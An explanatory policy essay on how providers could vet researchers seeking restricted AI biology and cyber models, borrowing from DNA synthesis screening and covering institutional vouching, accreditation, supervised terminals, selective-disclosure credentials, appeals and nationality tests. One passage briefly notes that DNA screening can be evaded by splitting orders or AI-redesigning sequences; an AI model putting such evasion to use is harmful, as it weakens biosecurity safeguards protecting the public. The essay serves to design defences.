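Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer could use it to make a pathogen without ever having a live sample. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes how suppliers check for this:

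1. When a customer opens an account, the company verifies their identity and basic legitimacy.
2. When the customer places an order, the company checks the delivery and payment details. It also looks for "sequences of concern", which could help someone build a dangerous organism.
3. If it finds none, it ships the order.
4. If it finds one, it asks who will use the DNA and what for, and then decides whether to ship.

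Under this tiered approach, every customer proves who they are, but only those who order sequences of concern have to show a legitimate use. Recent British guidance, an international standard and the gene synthesis industry's protocol all support it, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* explains that US guidance also encourages customers to declare sequences of concern and send their proof with the order, which reduces follow-up work.

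The checks seem cheap on average. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking legitimacy, but calls cost a major barrier to wider screening. Companies and researchers consulted on the US guidance said the biggest expense was paying experts to review false alarms.

AI providers would face the same problem. If 100,000 users a year made high-risk requests, checking their IDs at $2 each would cost $200,000. Having an expert spend half an hour on each user, at $100 an hour, would add $5 million. Anthropic could afford this, but a university laboratory that hosts a protein design tool for a few thousand users might struggle to pay for the same checks.

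*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that DNA screening can miss attackers because watchlists differ between countries and an attacker may work at a legitimate institution. Customers can also evade screening by splitting an order into fragments, or by using AI to redesign a sequence so that the software doesn't recognise it. Governments could instead license every customer, but that would severely restrict the market.

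The checks are also largely voluntary. According to the Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, the US framework for federally funded buyers came from an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes a 2026 bill in Congress that would make screening compulsory, and a similar one in California. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still found no binding verification regime for DNA synthesis or access to AI models.

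AI providers can copy DNA companies by looking at the request before investigating the person, but they have less time and no delivery address to check. A DNA company can hold an order for days while it confirms that the address belongs to a real laboratory, whereas a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds. Researchers who expect to ask sensitive questions would therefore need a way to prove their legitimacy in advance.

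### Institutions and national bodies that vouch for researchers

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that researchers apply for access to AI tools through their own institutions instead of the companies that host the tools. A biologist's university, for example, would confirm her identity, role and purpose, and the host would accept this confirmation if the university were on a list of trusted institutions. The host would then screen the tool's output and watch for behaviour that doesn't fit the stated purpose. If someone who claims to study mitochondria started generating viral proteins, a person would review the case before the host suspended the account.

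Institutions could also sponsor outsiders. The retired virologist who works alone could ask her old university to vouch for her, which OpenAI's programmes don't clearly allow. The university might well refuse, because any misuse would damage its standing with hosts. Feldman and colleagues would treat such a refusal as a further sign of risk. That seems harsh, since a university may refuse only because its lawyers are cautious.

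Under the proposal, hosts would refuse people and organisations on named US lists of sanctions targets, terrorist groups and restricted entities, along with anyone convicted of a biological weapons offence. They wouldn't exclude any country as such. A researcher at Beihang University in Beijing would be refused because the US Commerce Department lists her employer, but a researcher at an unlisted Chinese university could get access if the host trusted that university. Anthropic's current rule excludes both researchers.

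Feldman and colleagues think hosts could start immediately, without new laws, and that a single request would add little to the paperwork researchers already do. They admit that a state could set up a front institution and that the scheme might miss a careful insider. They also want hosts to share a list of banned users, so that someone who loses access to one tool can't move to another. A researcher banned by mistake would then be shut out by every host that uses the list, yet the proposal leaves appeals to each host. Hosts shouldn't share such a list until they have agreed on a way to correct it.

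A national body could vet researchers instead. Britain already does this for confidential official statistics, under the Digital Economy Act 2017:

1. The researcher shows that she has a suitable degree or enough experience with data.
2. She takes a course on handling confidential records, passes a test and signs a declaration.
3. A panel decides whether her project is ethical and serves the public good.
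4. She analyses the data in a secure environment, from which she can't copy it.
5. Staff check her results for anything that could identify a person before they let them out.

The scheme has no citizenship test, although researchers normally have to connect from inside the UK. Officials can worry less about nationality because they rely on training, project approval and a setting from which researchers can't easily remove data.

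An accreditation scheme for AI access would spare researchers from being vetted separately by every provider. It would need an accrediting body in each country, and providers would have to decide which bodies to trust. If they rejected every accreditation from Iran or Russia, they would still be excluding those countries entirely. A government could also use accreditation to keep its critics away from the best tools.

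Having one American body vet users from every country would also cause problems. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought some foreign users would find it difficult to take part in a platform run by the US government. One said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

An international body might win more trust. CEPI, the vaccine funder, is developing rules for access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform. At a workshop it held in Nairobi in March 2026 with the World Health Organization's Africa office, participants said decisions about trusted users should take account of local context, and that the people overseeing those decisions should be representative.

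Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments negotiate guaranteed access for their countries. This could protect a hospital in France from another overnight shutdown, but it would help Nigeria less because poorer countries have less to bargain with. Providers would also still need a way to decide which individuals to trust.

### Supervised access in place of refusal

A provider with doubts about someone could offer them supervised access instead of refusing them. The British statistics scheme, for example, lets people who lack the usual qualifications get provisional accreditation and work under a fully accredited colleague.

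For AI evaluators, Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, logs of each session, and environments that prevent users from exporting files. Suppose the Tsinghua professor on sabbatical at Oxford wants to use a restricted biology model. Oxford could give her a fixed terminal and credentials that expire when her visit ends, limit her to the topics in her project, and have a biosafety officer read the logs every week.

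A vetted local institute, in Lagos or Nairobi for example, might run some sensitive analyses for smaller laboratories that can't set up their own controls, then send them the results. OpenAI's internal-use rule would make this difficult with GPT-Rosalind.

Supervision works best when the thing to protect is too big to memorise. A secure room can stop an auditor from leaving with a model's weights, but a biologist could still memorise a short protocol. For dangerous knowledge, the provider still has to either decide in advance whether to trust the person or filter the model's answers more strictly.

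A supervised terminal is expensive because somebody has to run it and read the logs. If a university sent only its Chinese and Iranian researchers there, it would be applying a milder nationality rule. It would be fairer to base supervision on the task or on which credentials a person lacks.

### Credentials that prove one fact

A researcher may have to prove that she has approval to work on viruses, but the provider doesn't necessarily need to know her name, birthday or nationality. Digital credentials can separate these facts. One common method works as follows:

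1. The university vets her and lists facts about her, such as her name, nationality, job and approved field. It combines each fact with a random number and converts the result into a code, called a hash, that nobody can practically reverse.
2. It adds its digital signature to the list of codes and sends everything to an app on her phone.
3. When a provider asks about her field, the app sends the signed codes, along with that one fact and its random number.
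4. The provider converts the fact in the same way and checks that the result matches a code the university signed.

The provider learns that the researcher is approved to study viruses but can't learn anything useful from the other codes. The app also holds a secret key tied to the credential, so a thief who copied only the credential couldn't use it.

With this method, the app shows the same signature each time, so two providers that compared records could tell that they had the same user. The university can prevent this by issuing a batch of single-use credentials. A more advanced method, a zero-knowledge proof, lets the app prove to the provider that it holds a valid signature without showing it.

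Much of the technology is ready. Internet engineers published a standard for the hashing method in 2025, and Google has built zero-knowledge proofs of age into its phone wallet. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Universities have used a simpler system for years. When a researcher logs in to read a journal, her university can tell the publisher that she is on staff without giving her name. An AI provider could accept the same login today, but it would prove only her affiliation, not that anyone had approved her for virology.

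Credentials for sensitive AI research hardly exist yet. *Know Your Researcher Bio*, a hackathon prototype, turns one human-reviewed decision into a signed credential that several organisations can check without seeing the applicant's file. The demonstration used an AI biology portal, a DNA order and a benchtop DNA machine. No major AI provider is known to accept anything similar for its restricted models.

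Providers may object that they need names to trace misuse and keep banned users out. To address this, the university could give each researcher a permanent pseudonym, different for each provider. Anthropic could then ban the pseudonym, and the university could reveal the name if investigators had good grounds. But a front institution can also sign credentials, so providers would still have to decide which institutions to trust.

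The same privacy technology could prove that someone is not a citizen of any of ten listed countries without revealing which passport she holds. This would make a nationality ban cheaper to enforce and less intrusive for the people it lets in, but no fairer to those it excludes.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Any check will wrongly reject some people, so they need a way to find out and object. Providers have adopted parts of a fair procedure, but no large provider is known to offer all of it.

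| Safeguard | What providers had adopted by late 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic lists the evidence it wants for its cyber tiers. OpenAI describes what it looks for in biology applicants | A clear account of what leads to refusal |
| Deadlines | Anthropic's targets of two days and two weeks | A remedy when a review runs late |
| Reasons | Some refusals point to a fault the user can fix, such as a blurry photo | Specific reasons for rejecting a research application |
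| Appeal | Company staff reconsider some decisions, and some applicants can reapply | A reviewer outside the company |
| Refusals by country | None known | All of it |

Governments haven't done better. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, said in July that officials had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models. The White House again denied approving releases, so rejected companies still had no acknowledged decision to challenge. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found uncertainty over who belonged to the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to advanced models. Data protection law gives some users in Europe a right to human review, but no government appears to have created an independent appeal specifically for researchers refused access to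 an AI model.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a possible template for appeals. If a social media platform suspends a user in the EU, it must generally give reasons and let the user complain. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding. A similar system for AI providers would need reviewers who understand virology or cybersecurity and can see confidential evidence. Providers could keep their detection methods secret and still tell an applicant whether the problem was her identity, her employer, her project or her past use.

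Outside review costs money, and attackers would appeal too. A provider could limit each applicant to one appeal per decision and keep the sensitive features off until the appeal ends. Ordinary access should continue unless there are signs of misuse.

Publishing refusal rates by country would help outsiders see whether a neutral rule has uneven effects. If a provider rejected 6% of German applicants and 30% of Nigerian ones, it would have reason to check whether its reviewers recognise Nigerian qualifications, though the gap wouldn't prove bias because the applications might differ. For countries with only a few applicants, the provider could combine several years of data to protect applicants' privacy.

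### The case for a narrow state-affiliation test

All these proposals assume that a provider can judge whether a researcher is trustworthy. Supporters of nationality tests reply that even an honest researcher may be forced to help her government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A researcher could pass every check on her identity, purpose and past conduct, and an official could still demand her cooperation a year later.

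This is a serious argument, and it is strongest for companies. A government can threaten a company's licence, offices and staff, and whoever controls the company can order employees to comply. Who owns a company and where it is based are reasonable evidence of that power.

Family in a country, property there or a plan to return is more likely than citizenship to make someone easy for its government to pressure. A naturalised Canadian with parents in Shanghai may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto. A provider could ask about relatives, but that would penalise people for having family whom a government might threaten. The government may also have easier options than pressuring a user, such as buying access through a reseller or downloading an open-weight model.

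The argument therefore justifies a test only for things a state couldn't readily get elsewhere. A narrow version might work like this:

- It covers model weights, unreleased models and a few specialised tools, such as those for attacking power grids. It ends for any tool once an equally capable open-weight model is available.
- It looks mainly at current ties to a state, such as a job at a military university or a contract that requires a researcher to share results with a government.
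- Nationality alone can lead to a closer review but never to a refusal, much as a link to a high-risk country does in banking.
- The provider considers supervised access before it refuses.
- A public authority names the countries, explains why and renews the list every two years. Refused applicants can appeal to someone independent.

US law already has a nationality test that is narrow in some of these ways. It bars citizens of countries that the State Department designates as sponsors of terrorism from handling certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but exempts US permanent residents. The test covers few materials and few countries, and China and Russia are not among them. But it bans the people it covers outright instead of prompting a closer review.

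Under the narrow AI test, the Iranian student in Zurich would keep her ordinary accounts and could apply for a restricted biology model on the same terms as her Swiss classmates. The Tsinghua professor would keep ordinary access at Oxford. If she wanted to examine a model's weights, the provider would ask about her obligations to Tsinghua and might offer her the supervised terminal. An employee of a Chinese military university would probably not get the weights. Like any such test, this one would mostly refuse innocent people, but it would refuse far fewer of them than a ban on their whole country.
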